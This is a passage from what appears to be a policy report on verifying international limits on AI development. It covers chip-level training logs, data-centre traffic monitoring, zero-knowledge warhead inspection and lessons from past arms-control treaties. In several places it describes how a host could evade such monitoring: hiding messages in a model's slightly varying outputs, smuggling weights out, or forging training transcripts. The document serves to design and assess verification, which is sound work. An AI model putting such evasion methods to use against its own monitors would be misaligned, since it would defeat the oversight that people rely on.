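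This is too optimistic if the methods tend to fail together. A very small and disciplined project might escape all four, and analysts convinced there is nothing to find may dismiss evidence from every source, as American analysts discounted the calcium shipments from Bitterfeld. Suppose half of all such projects are invisible to every method, while the other half are twice as easy to find as before. Each method still has the same average success rate, but the four together can find at most half of the projects.

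| | Chance of finding the project in one year | Chance that it exists after one silent year | After two silent years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods fail independently | 62% | 9% | 3% |
| Half of projects are invisible to all methods | 45% | 12% | 11% |

When failures are correlated, the second year adds almost nothing. The service would already have found most of the projects it could find, and further waiting could not bring the estimate below 11%. To learn more, it would need a method that doesn't share the weaknesses of the others. Whistleblowing might be one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by researchers at MIRI, notes that a data centre involves many people, from AI researchers to cooling technicians. It predicts that some of them would come forward, because states would sign such a treaty only if worry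 about AI were widespread. Whistleblowing seems less likely in a country that punishes leaks severely, or where few of the people involved share the worry.

False alarms weaken the evidence too. Suppose there is a 20% chance that at least one of the four independent methods will wrongly report a hidden project in a year when none exists. A year without an alarm then leaves an 11% chance that there is a project. An alarm raises that chance only to 44%, so it would more likely be false than true. If the service could cut the false-alarm rate to 5%, an alarm would mean a 76% chance of a real project. The obvious way to check an alarm is to visit the suspect site, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends satellite images and open sources especially in combination with such inspections.

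## Experimental methods for proving compliance without revealing capability

A rival needs evidence from inside a data centre to find out what its chips are doing, but the host will not want that evidence to reveal the model, its training methods or its abilities. Nuclear scientists have worked for decades on the similar problem of showing an inspector that an object is a real warhead without revealing its design.

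### Checking a warhead without seeing inside it

If two states agree to dismantle a hundred warheads each, each will want to be sure that the other is destroying real warheads and not dummies. Radiation measurements could verify this, but they would also reveal the warheads' design. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) ask whether it is possible to convince someone that an object is a nuclear weapon without telling them anything else.

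The traditional solution is an information barrier, a sealed device that measures the warhead, analyses the data and shows the inspector only a pass or a fail. Both sides have to trust the device. The host may have rigged it to pass dummies, and the inspector may have hidden something in it that records the measurements. Devices that both sides can trust have proved difficult to build.

In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method for verifying a nuclear warhead without ever recording its secret design. They adapted the zero-knowledge proof, an idea from cryptography that lets a checker confirm a statement is true without learning anything else. The inspector sends neutrons through the warhead towards a set of detectors. Some parts block more neutrons than others, so the counts would normally form a rough picture of the inside. To prevent this, the host secretly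 preloads each detector before the inspection with a count chosen so that a genuine warhead will bring every detector to the same agreed total.

In this invented example, the agreed total is 1,000:

| | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret preload | 700 | 400 | 550 |
| Count from a genuine warhead | 300 | 600 | 450 |
| **Total the inspector sees** | **1,000** | **1,000** | **1,000** |
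| Count from a dummy | 500 | 600 | 450 |
| **Total the inspector sees** | **1,200** | **1,000** | **1,000** |

The inspector sees only the totals. A genuine warhead gives 1,000 at every detector, as the inspector expected, so the result reveals nothing about the design. The dummy is exposed by a different total at detector A. Real counts also vary at random, typically by about 32 either side of 1,000. The preload adds its own random variation so that the total varies by the same amount whatever the warhead's design. Otherwise, the size of the variation could reveal the design.

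A dishonest host might prepare a false preload to match a dummy. The host therefore has to supply one set of detectors for each item, including a reference warhead that the inspector already believes to be genuine, perhaps because the inspector picked it from a deployed missile. The inspector then randomly assigns the sets to the items.

Suppose there are ten items, and all except the reference warhead are dummies. The host prepares nine false sets and one true one. There is a 10% chance that the true set goes to the reference warhead, which is the only way everything matches. If the test also misses 10% of mismatches, the host escapes detection 19% of the time. Three rounds with fresh random choices would cut that to under 1%. A host that is caught may also reveal part of the real design, because the preload and the item no longer cancel out.

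Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the method with two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel under a metal hood. Their detectors were glass tubes full of tiny droplets, some of which turned into visible bubbles when struck by neutrons, and had no electronics to tamper with. The agreed total was about 1,190 bubbles.

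When the hidden cubes matched the reference, the totals differed from 1,190 by no more than chance would explain. Three altered arrangements stood out clearly. In a fourth, the team replaced one steel cube with an aluminium one, which produced a deviation large enough to occur by chance only 1.3% of the time. An inspector would have caught this swap with a false-alarm rate of 5% but missed it with a rate of 1%. Philippe and colleagues suggest repeating the test in such cases.

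The experiment used seven detectors, one viewing angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, so it supports the principle but doesn't show that inspectors could use the method on warheads. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, 2016) describes a different method that also hides the measurements without electronics or software.

Two features of the warhead method also apply to AI. The host commits itself before it knows what the inspector will check, and the inspector learns only whether two things match.

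### Re-checking samples of a training run

The AI methods rely on hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and recovering the file from the hash is impractical. A state that hands over a hash today can therefore prove later that it hasn't altered the file, without showing the file to anyone in the meantime.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a way to use hashes to prove that nobody had trained a forbidden model on a given set of chips. At random moments, perhaps once every ten days, software built into each chip copies whatever part of a model's weights is in the chip's memory. The owner keeps the copy, and the chip stores a hash of it. The owner also keeps a transcript of every training run, which includes the settings, the training data in order, and copies of the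 whole model saved at regular intervals.

Inspectors later choose some chips at random, check that nobody has tampered with them, and read the stored hashes. For each hash, the owner has to produce the transcript of the training run that led to the hashed weights, but it gives inspectors only a hash of that transcript as well.

The two sides then test the transcript on a small group of computers that both trust and that are isolated from the outside world. The owner loads the full transcript, and software confirms that it matches the hashes. The software then repeats a few segments of the training, starting each from a saved copy of the model and checking that the result roughly matches the next saved copy. Finally, it checks the transcript against the agreed rule and reports a pass or a fail. The inspectors never see the data, settings or weights.

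Repeating segments takes much less compute than repeating the whole run. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the owner has falsified 50 of them. If the software repeats 50 segments at random, it uses about 5% of the compute of the original training and has a 92% chance of hitting at least one false segment. Shavit points out that developers would accept a 1% overhead much more easily than a 20% one, so the number of segments matters.

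Inspectors can catch a large training run by checking a small sample of chips. By Shavit's figures, a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 4,000 H100s for a year. If a state owns 100,000 H100s, each randomly chosen chip has almost a 4% chance of holding evidence of the run, so 60 inspections over the year give a 90% chance of finding some. A run of 10²⁵ operations leaves evidence on far fewer chips, so the same 90% chance requires about 770 inspections.

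Shavit estimated that enforcing a limit of 10²⁵ operations per run worldwide would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 employed by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 2021. The estimate leaves out the cost of the trusted computers and of storing the transcripts, which could be larger. The method is also guaranteed to catch only runs of at least twice the limit it is set to, so inspectors would have to set it to half the limit they wanted to enforce.

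The weakest part of the scheme is the test of the transcript. A state might construct a false transcript that leads to the right weights, and it might be willing to spend more on this than on the training itself. Shavit left the problem open, and researchers had already defeated some of the simpler tests that his scheme builds on. It helps the inspectors that the state has to commit to its transcript before it knows how they will test it, and they can keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does.

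AI chips also run climate models and other scientific work, and Shavit found no simple way to distinguish these uses from training. He would therefore exempt some chips at first, and the guarantee would cover only the rest.

### Six kinds of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* breaks the problem into four questions: whether a declared model came from the declared training, whether it has the properties that the rules require, whether the owner has accounted for all the work done in its known data centres, and whether the owner has hidden data centres. Shavit's scheme mostly addresses the first three.

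The paper proposes six layers of evidence. Three are technical: security features built into AI chips, devices that monitor the cables between them, and sensors such as power meters. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. According to the paper, each layer could eventually verify compliance alone, so a state would have to defeat all six at once to cheat undetected.

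That seems optimistic, because both the cable monitors and the sensors need a trusted facility to analyse sensitive records, and a state that corrupted the facility could defeat both layers at once. According to the paper, states will probably be able to get around all three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. States could start interviews and whistleblower programmes much sooner, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

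Confidential computing is the chip feature closest to use. A chip that supports it runs a program in a protected area that the machine's operator can't read, and signs a certificate identifying the program it ran. A state could use such a certificate to prove that it had run an agreed safety test on a particular model, without showing anyone the model. Cloud companies already offer some versions because their customers want to keep data private from them.

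These features would be much harder to protect under a treaty, because the state that owns the chips would have a reason to cheat and could spend years trying to defeat them in its own laboratories. Shavit notes that security specialists generally expect someone with unlimited physical access to succeed, though the attack will often leave damage that an inspector can find. Certificates would therefore need physical inspections to back them up.

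Chip features that would be more useful for a treaty tend to be less ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) ranked 20 mechanisms by feasibility. Most of the highly feasible ones offered monitoring or administrative enforcement. Meters that record how much computation a chip has done, proofs of how a model was trained, and remote off-switches were still in research and development.

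### Monitoring the cables

Another approach is to monitor everything that enters or leaves the data centre, without altering the chips. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) includes a version of this idea. IAPS, some of whose staff contributed to the report, explains that it assumes poor technical and political conditions so that its conclusions don't depend on goodwill. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) has since set out a detailed design.

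In one design, the host cuts every connection between the data centre and the outside world except those that pass through a monitoring device. The device hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspector, while the host stores the traffic itself. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random. The host takes the matching records to a secure facility, where computers repeat the work and check that the declared model gives the recorded answers to the recorded questions.

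The number of checks an inspector needs doesn't depend on the amount of traffic. With 3,200 random checks, the inspector has a 96% chance of catching a host that has falsified one record in a thousand, whether the data centre handles a million records or a trillion.

The design also tries to solve the problem of the sealed box. Each side supplies the parts of the device that it relies on, and optical splitters give each side a copy of the other's signals. The host can check that the inspector receives only hashes, and the inspector can check that the host hasn't altered them. Each side contributes half of the process for generating random numbers, so neither can choose the result. The device therefore needs no processor that both sides trust, but the design doesn't settle who builds and guards the facility that repeats the work.

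Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that the device only makes it hard to get the results of forbidden work out of the data centre unnoticed. It doesn't prevent the work itself, and some results are valuable even when very short. Hidden messages in a model's ordinary answers are a greater concern. Computers don't always produce the same answer twice, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences, which a cheating host could exploit to hide messages. In the worst case, the host might smuggle a whole model out of a very large data centre within days.

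The best remedy is to make the answers exactly repeatable. Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that does this for a leading model, supposedly with little loss of speed. If that works in practice, inspectors would no longer have to tolerate any differences between answers.

The team has tested the design only in a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries over 2,500 times as much. Other engineers have built devices that clean network traffic at that speed, so speed probably isn't the main obstacle. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, and that the parts would cost less than the engineers' time.

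### The first prototypes

Some companies have started to build such systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that monitors the network of a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and reruns samples of their computations. Amodo is also working on power measurement and on ways to prove that a computer's memory has been wiped. It has reported no results from the pilot.

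The start-up Lucid Computing is running a test site with H100 servers at a government-funded research institute in Europe. According to Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the institute's own experts will try to defeat the equipment, and Lucid won't see their plan in advance. Lucid and the institute agreed on publication terms before the testing began, and Amodo says these include publishing failures. This is a better arrangement than a company testing its own product.

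Experimental work is still small in scale. Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* offers researchers free access to a second site, in California, with one cabinet of equipment and no guaranteed AI chips. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes an overall design and recommends that critics attack it on paper before anyone does so in a laboratory.

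The main technical methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it could prove | What the inspector sees | What leaks anyway | What both sides must trust | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged weights and repeated training | The owner trained its models as declared | Serial numbers, hashes, pass or fail | Number of chips, probably the number and timing of runs | The chips' built-in software and the sealed computers | A design with an unsolved central step |
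| Confidential computing | A particular program ran on a particular model | A signed certificate | Whatever the certificate names | The chip's designer and manufacturer | On sale, but for protection against weaker attackers |
| Network monitoring and repeated work | Traffic in and out came from declared work | Hashes, pass or fail | Probably how busy the site is | The site's isolation and the facility that repeats the work | Simulation, with a hardware pilot under way |
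| Power meters and other sensors | The declared work accounts for all the chips' activity | Readings, or only the result of analysing them | How busy the site is, if inspectors see the readings | The sensors and the sealed enclosures around the chips | Early development |

In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that new tools could make AI governance credible without forcing states or companies to reveal their secrets. The designs make this plausible, but no published test has shown a complete system catching someone determined to cheat.

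### A limit on training computation, step by step

Suppose two states agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. One of them declares 100,000 H100s and lets inspectors count them. Counting isn't enough, because at 40% of their top speed these chips could reach the limit in 29 days.

The state therefore also has to account for what the chips did. Over a year, they could perform about 12.6 times the computation allowed for a single training run. The state might declare that it used 70% of this capacity to serve customers and 25% for training runs that each stayed below the limit, and that the remaining 5% was idle or under repair. It supports the declaration with hashes it handed over during the work.

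The inspectors choose some of these hashes at random. In the sealed facility, computers repeat samples of the work to confirm that the state described it accurately, for example as customer service, and that each training run was as small as declared. They also have to check where each run started, because the state could otherwise divide one large run into several small ones, each continuing from the last. Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that the state generates by a known procedure.

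Finally, the computers add everything up. An unexplained 5% is worth about 6 × 10²⁵ operations a year, too little for a forbidden run. Two years' worth would be enough, so the inspectors would have to keep a running total or demand more precise accounts. A state with more chips would need more precise accounts from the start, because with a million chips, any unexplained share above about 0.8% could hide a forbidden run within a year.

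The state has to disclose the number, type and location of its chips and let inspectors examine some of them. The sealed facility needs data on the size of each run and how the state divided its chips between training and serving, but it could withhold these figures and report only that no run broke the limit and that the unexplained share was small enough. The state can keep the training data, methods, weights, test scores and purpose of each model secret from the inspectors.

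So the rival mostly learns about hardware, which it could have estimated from satellite images anyway. This comes fairly close to restoring private information. But if both states want the largest model they can get, each will guess that the other's biggest run is just under the limit. Each then knows they are close in scale, though not who has the better algorithms. In the 2013 race model, a known near-tie is the most dangerous situation. A limit that inspectors can enforce leaves less room to race, but the states could still cut corners on safety testing, which the limit doesn't cover.

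### Why a limit on capability is harder to check

A limit on computation only roughly targets the abilities states fear, such as helping to build a biological weapon or take down a power grid. States could instead ban those abilities directly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats the two kinds of rule as largely the same technical problem, because once inspectors know which model a state trained, they can run any test on it inside the sealed facility. Both rules do require largely the same equipment, but the tests themselves cause further difficulties.

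One problem with testing a model for dangerous capabilities is who writes the questions. If the developer knows them in advance, it can train its model to fail. If a rival writes them in secret, the developer has to let the rival's software run on its best model. The questions could also reveal what the rival knows about biological weapons or power grids.

A model's failure on a test is also weak evidence that it lacks an ability, because it might succeed after a little more training or with better tools. Shavit's scheme allows testers to train the model further inside the sealed computers and retest it, which would help. But the testers would need to be as good at this as the people who might misuse the model, and they might have to work without seeing the model's answers.

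Repeated tests can also reveal far more than a single test. On the race models' scale from 0 to 10, suppose the rule forbids a capability above 8. If the model passes, the rival learns only that its capability is between 0 and 8. But if the rival can choose a new threshold after each result, it can determine the model's capability to within about 0.3 of a point in five tests. An agreement on capability would therefore have to limit the number of tests and fix the thresholds in advance.

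| | Limit on training computation | Limit on dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | Inspectors see them | Inspectors see them |
| Training records | Checked by sampling, in the sealed facility | Needed to prove which model the state trained |
| Weights | Saved copies enter the sealed facility | The finished model runs there, perhaps for weeks |
| Test questions | None | Both sides must accept them without the developer preparing for them |
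| What a pass reveals about capability | A loose ceiling | The result of each test |

Under a capability limit, inspectors also have to check that the model in use is the one that passed. Amodo gives this as an example of a claim its tools might one day prove.

States could combine the two rules by testing only models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Most models would then never enter the sealed facility, and the rival would learn only how much computation was used to train them. The largest models, whose owners have the most to hide, would still need testing.

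### Suspect hardware and spying inspectors

American companies design most of the world's leading AI chips, so a Chinese government might well suspect that the chips' security features send information to the US government. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that there were any. The United States would have similar doubts about a certificate signed by a Huawei chip. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of ways to verify how a chip was made, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent.

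Shavit proposes publishing the design of the security component so that anyone can look for back doors. Several leading chip companies have agreed to adopt one such open design. But checking the design can't show whether a factory has produced something slightly different. In the warhead protocol, the inspector picks some detectors from a larger batch for the inspection and can take the rest home to examine. States could do the same with monitoring devices. A manufacturer that put a back door in every device would probably be caught, and one that put it in only a few couldn't know where they would end up.

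The inspection equipment could be used to spy, since it sits on every cable that carries the host's secrets. The optical splitters are a good safeguard for the device because the host can read everything the inspector receives. The sealed facility is a bigger risk because it has to handle complete copies of the host's models, and a spy who got something out of it would gain more than one who had broken into a single company. The inspector has reason to doubt the results if the facility is on the host's territory, while the host has reason to fear theft if it is anywhere else. Keeping the facility offline and wiping its memory after each check would reduce the danger. Keeping it small would also help, and it can be small because it only has to repeat samples.

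Off-switches raise a different fear, because a state that let a rival help control one would give that rival a way to shut down its data centres in a crisis. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include some form of off-switch. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends that several parties should have to approve any use of such tools. Keeping off-switches out of the monitoring equipment would be simpler and would make the equipment easier to accept. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* adds that governments might turn verification tools to harmful ends, and that published research on them could help evaders. The risk of helping evaders is one reason for an agreement to keep some tests secret.

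### Hidden sites and shrinking limits

None of these methods can prove anything about chips a state never declared. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think the search for hidden data centres is the part of verification most likely to fail. They also find that existing proposals focus more on monitoring known sites.

How easily a state could hide a forbidden training run depends on the limit. Proposed limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At 40% of top speed, a run of 10²⁷ operations would occupy about 80,000 H100s for a year, which would be hard to hide. A run of 10²⁴ would need only about 80, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that 100 fit into a 12-metre container with no noticeable cooling equipment outside.

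Koopmanschap and Barten reply that states may have to search for hidden chips only once. If governments track every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, a state can hide only the chips it already had when the agreement began, and those will wear out and fall behind newer ones. This argument holds only if tracking works from the first day and no state builds an advanced chip factory in secret. They think such a factory is infeasible for now.

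Better algorithms have the opposite effect. If efficiency triples each year, as it roughly did for language models up to 2023, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years to rule out the same models. For the state with 100,000 chips, the unexplained share of its computing that could hide a forbidden run within a year would shrink from 8% to 0.9%, and the number of chip inspections would rise about ninefold. Both changes seem manageable for declared sites, if the accounts can be made that precise.

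Over the same two years, the number of chips needed for a year-long forbidden run at a hidden site would fall from about 8,000 to about 900. Koopmanschap and Barten note that at around 1,000 chips, a data centre's cooling equipment looks much like that of a hospital or a supermarket. Even if inspectors lowered the limit every year, they could still lose the ability to enforce it at sites they don't know about.

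States could slow the fall by restricting research into more efficient algorithms. But such research needs relatively few chips, so the restrictions would be harder to verify than the limit they were meant to protect.

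## How past agreements handled inspection and spying

No state has let a rival check its AI systems under a treaty, but governments have been checking each other's weapons by agreement since 1972. In the best cases, each side learned little more than whether the other was keeping the rules. In Iraq, American spies used UN inspections as cover, which gave the Iraqi government a good excuse to keep the inspectors out.

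### Spying that both sides allowed

In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, and an Interim Agreement, which froze the number of long-range missile launchers on each side. Each country would use its own national technical means, mainly satellites, to check the other's compliance, and neither agreement provided for inspectors.

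In Article XII of the treaty and Article V of the Interim Agreement, each side promised not to interfere with the other's technical means or use deliberate concealment to obstruct them. The Soviet Union, which had shot down a U-2 twelve years earlier, thus agreed to let American satellites photograph its missile fields.

These promises were narrow and didn't protect human spies. The ban on concealment covered only what the agreements limited, and it didn't require either country to change its usual building practices, so work normally done inside a factory could stay there.

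The negotiators also chose limits that satellites could check. The Interim Agreement counted launchers because silos and submarines are visible from above, while spare missiles and warheads are not. Each side could therefore put more warheads on each missile without breaking the agreement, and both did. A limit on AI chips would have a similar weakness, because developers could still improve their algorithms.

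Satellites couldn't show how well a missile flew, so the Americans listened to the measurements that Soviet missiles radioed to the ground during tests. Soviet engineers began to encrypt these measurements. SALT II, a 1979 treaty that never formally took effect, banned encryption only where it hindered checks on compliance, and the two governments argued about when it did. START I, signed in 1991, banned nearly all such encryption and required the two sides to exchange recordings of the measurements.

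In 1983, American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, and this one was far inland. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted, and did not admit the violation until 1989. The satellites found the radar long before it could work, but their photographs could not prove what it was for.

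### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. In negotiations, the United States at first demanded the right to inspect almost any suspicious site. When the Soviet Union began to accept intrusive inspections, American officials had to consider what its inspectors might see in American weapons plants and intelligence buildings, and they dropped the demand. The final treaty allowed inspections only at listed sites.

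The hardest site to check was a Soviet factory at Votkinsk. It had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still made the permitted SS-25, which had a similar first stage. So up to 30 American inspectors could live beside the factory and watch its gate. They could measure containers large enough to hold an SS-20, X-ray part of a missile canister, and have up to eight canisters a year opened. At SS-25 bases, inspectors could measure neutrons from a closed canister, because the SS-20's three warheads gave a different pattern from the SS-25's single warhead. These tests showed the Americans which missile was inside but little about how it worked. Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a plant in Utah.

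By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. There was some friction, as in March 1990, when Soviet officials sent missiles out of Votkinsk without X-raying them during a dispute over the new X-ray machine. The inspections ended on schedule in 2001, and after that neither side had the right under the treaty to inspect the other's sites. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and the treaty ended in 2019.

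START I limited warheads as well as missiles, so inspectors needed a way to count warheads without learning their design. They chose a missile, and the host country opened its front end after putting covers over the warheads. New START, in force from 2011, kept this method and gave each missile an identification number. Inspectors could use a neutron detector only to confirm that an object the host had declared non-nuclear was in fact non-nuclear.

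New START allowed each side up to ten inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons. If 5% of a country's missiles secretly carried extra warheads and each inspection checked one missile at random, the inspectors would have a 40% chance of finding a violation within a year and a 79% chance within three. The two sides carried out 328 inspections of all kinds before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020, and inspections never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

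There seems to be no well-documented case of an INF or START inspection revealing a weapon design. A government might not admit such a loss, but both countries kept letting inspectors in for years, which they probably would not have done if they thought the losses were serious.

### Managed access to chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, addresses a problem closer to the one AI poses, because ordinary factories use much of the same equipment and many of the same ingredients as weapons plants. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the host may not refuse. In return, the host may shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, a right known as *managed access*.

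The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. It may also limit chemical analysis to checking whether relevant chemicals are present. The inspectors' instruments can run in a mode that reports only matches with a list of such chemicals, which makes them a working information barrier. But a host that withholds full access must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern in another way.

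Hosts also have time to prepare, because they do not have to let the team into the site until 108 hours after it arrives in the country. The team can watch the exits in the meantime. A cheat may not be able to clean up a chemical site in that time, because chemicals leave traces in pipes and drains, but someone running a data centre can delete a model in minutes. Managed access for AI would therefore depend on records that the state had committed to beforehand, such as the hashes in the experimental schemes.

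No member requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 28 years, so it is hard to know how well one would work. Routine inspections of declared sites have a better record, and by July 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile. But after Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, investigators concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017.

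The US law implementing the treaty lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and bars inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. Other countries could reasonably ask for the same exceptions, and a treaty full of them would give little assurance of compliance.

### A biological inspection treaty that failed

The 1972 convention against biological weapons has no inspectors, which made it easier for the Soviet Union to break. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol that would have required them to declare biodefence work and certain facilities, accept random visits, and allow investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said that no revision would make it acceptable.

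Mahley argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat, would endanger biodefence secrets and companies' confidential information, and might weaken export controls. Confidentiality was therefore only part of the case against it. The Bush administration was also sceptical of arms control treaties in general, and announced that December that the US would withdraw from the ABM Treaty.

The American objection was stronger for biology than it would have been for chemistry. A laboratory may legitimately keep an organism for vaccine work that another laboratory would use in a weapon, and it can grow a tiny sample into a large stock within days. Companies also treat some strains as trade secrets, so a swab that would help an inspector could also help a competitor. Inspectors would detect less than in chemistry for the same exposure of secrets, which worsens the trade-off between transparency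 and security. AI resembles biology here, because a copy of a model's weights is both the best sample an inspector could take and the owner's most valuable secret.

Supporters of the protocol replied that it already gave hosts a great deal of control over what visitors saw. In September 2001, *The New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built a model of a Soviet germ bomblet and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial parts. The administration called this work defensive and legal. A rival reading about it in a declaration might have interpreted it differently, so keeping the capability secret also kept intentions secret.

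### Spies among the inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and longer-range missile programmes, and created a commission, UNSCOM, to check that it did. UNSCOM had few resources of its own, so it borrowed staff, equipment and intelligence from governments, especially the US government.

Because Iraq hid material and lied about it, UNSCOM began eavesdropping in 1996 on the radio traffic of the security units it suspected of moving weapons and documents. But these units also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States wanted to overthrow, so the recordings could help find weapons or plan an attack on him.

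In January 1999, *The Washington Post* and *The Boston Globe* reported that the United States had used the eavesdropping for its own purposes. In March, the *Post* reported that American spies had also hidden equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras, without telling the commission's leaders. The inspectors had left in December 1998, just before American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days. The bombing targets included the security organisations around Saddam.

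Iraq never let UNSCOM back in. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced it with a commission whose staff worked for the UN instead of being on loan from governments. The commission's head, Hans Blix, wanted governments to give inspectors intelligence but receive none in return. His teams entered Iraq in November 2002, almost four years after the last inspectors had left.

The spying probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Iraq had been calling the inspectors spies for years, had expelled the Americans among them in 1997 and had largely stopped cooperating before the bombing. The revelations confirmed part of Iraq's accusation and made it harder for other governments to press it to readmit UNSCOM. During the gap, the United States lost its best source on Iraq's weapons. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but searchers found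 no such stockpiles after the invasion. The spying may thus have left the United States less informed about Iraq's weapons, which the inspections were meant to uncover.

### A promise not to steal for companies

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets through computer networks to give its companies a commercial advantage. They didn't promise to stop spying for military or political reasons.

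Nine months later, FireEye, an American security company, reported on 262 break-ins since 2013 by 72 groups that it believed were based in China. These groups were active in about 90% fewer networks than two years earlier. However, the decline began in mid-2014, a year before the promise. Earlier in 2014, the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and in 2015 it threatened sanctions. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and punishing corruption, which may have stopped officers from hacking for private profit.

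The hackers may also have become harder to detect. Suppose that victims notice and report 60 of 200 break-ins in one year, but report only 6 break-ins two years later. The hackers may have cut their break-ins to 20, with victims still noticing 30%, or they may have carried out 200 again, with victims noticing only 3%.

American officials later concluded that the theft had continued. In November 2018, the US Trade Representative found that China had not fundamentally changed its conduct, and Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China was well outside the agreement's limits. A month later, prosecutors charged two men with working with China's civilian intelligence service to break into companies that manage other firms' computer systems. China denied the accusations.

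Inspections would do little to enforce a ban on spying. Inspectors can visit silos and factories, but there is no equivalent place to check that a state isn't hacking. The 2015 promise also depended on the purpose of the theft. Stealing an aircraft engine design broke the promise if the aim was to help a manufacturer, but not if it was to assess a rival air force, and the same file could serve both aims.

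A government that catches the other side cheating may be unable to prove it without revealing how it found out. The best evidence that a rival's hackers have stopped would come from inside the rival's networks, so a state would have to spy to check that a ban on spying was being kept. A promise not to steal model weights would avoid arguments about purpose, since copying them for any reason would break it. But the dispute over distillation suggests that governments would still disagree about what counts as stealing.

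### American and Chinese talks on AI

China and the United States held their first official AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US treasury secretary Scott Bessent led the talks. Neither is mainly responsible for arms control. Days later, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and open a channel to warn each other of AI incidents. The White House fact sheet quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) includes a promise of another exchange by November but no definition of an incident. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.

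The American government has been firm about the limits of these talks. Stan quotes Kratsios, the president's science adviser, as warning that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. Each side would then learn how the other tests its models, but not how well the models did.

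Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The China-US dialogue on AI had apparently not yet taken place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave its date as the 27th, and Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Chinese opinion article published on 24 November, still described it as due that month. There seems to be no public account of that round, so it is unclear whether it took place or produced anything.

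The Shenzhen meeting produced an understanding about military AI, but only Bessent has described it. He gave two versions on 20 November, both reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. The second version would allow AI to choose individual targets once a person had started the operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

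Even a written version would be very hard to check. An inspector would need access to command systems, which a state would be extremely reluctant to show a rival, and the owner could change the software after the inspection. An officer who approved every recommendation within two seconds would also meet the wording's requirements.

### What an incident report gives away

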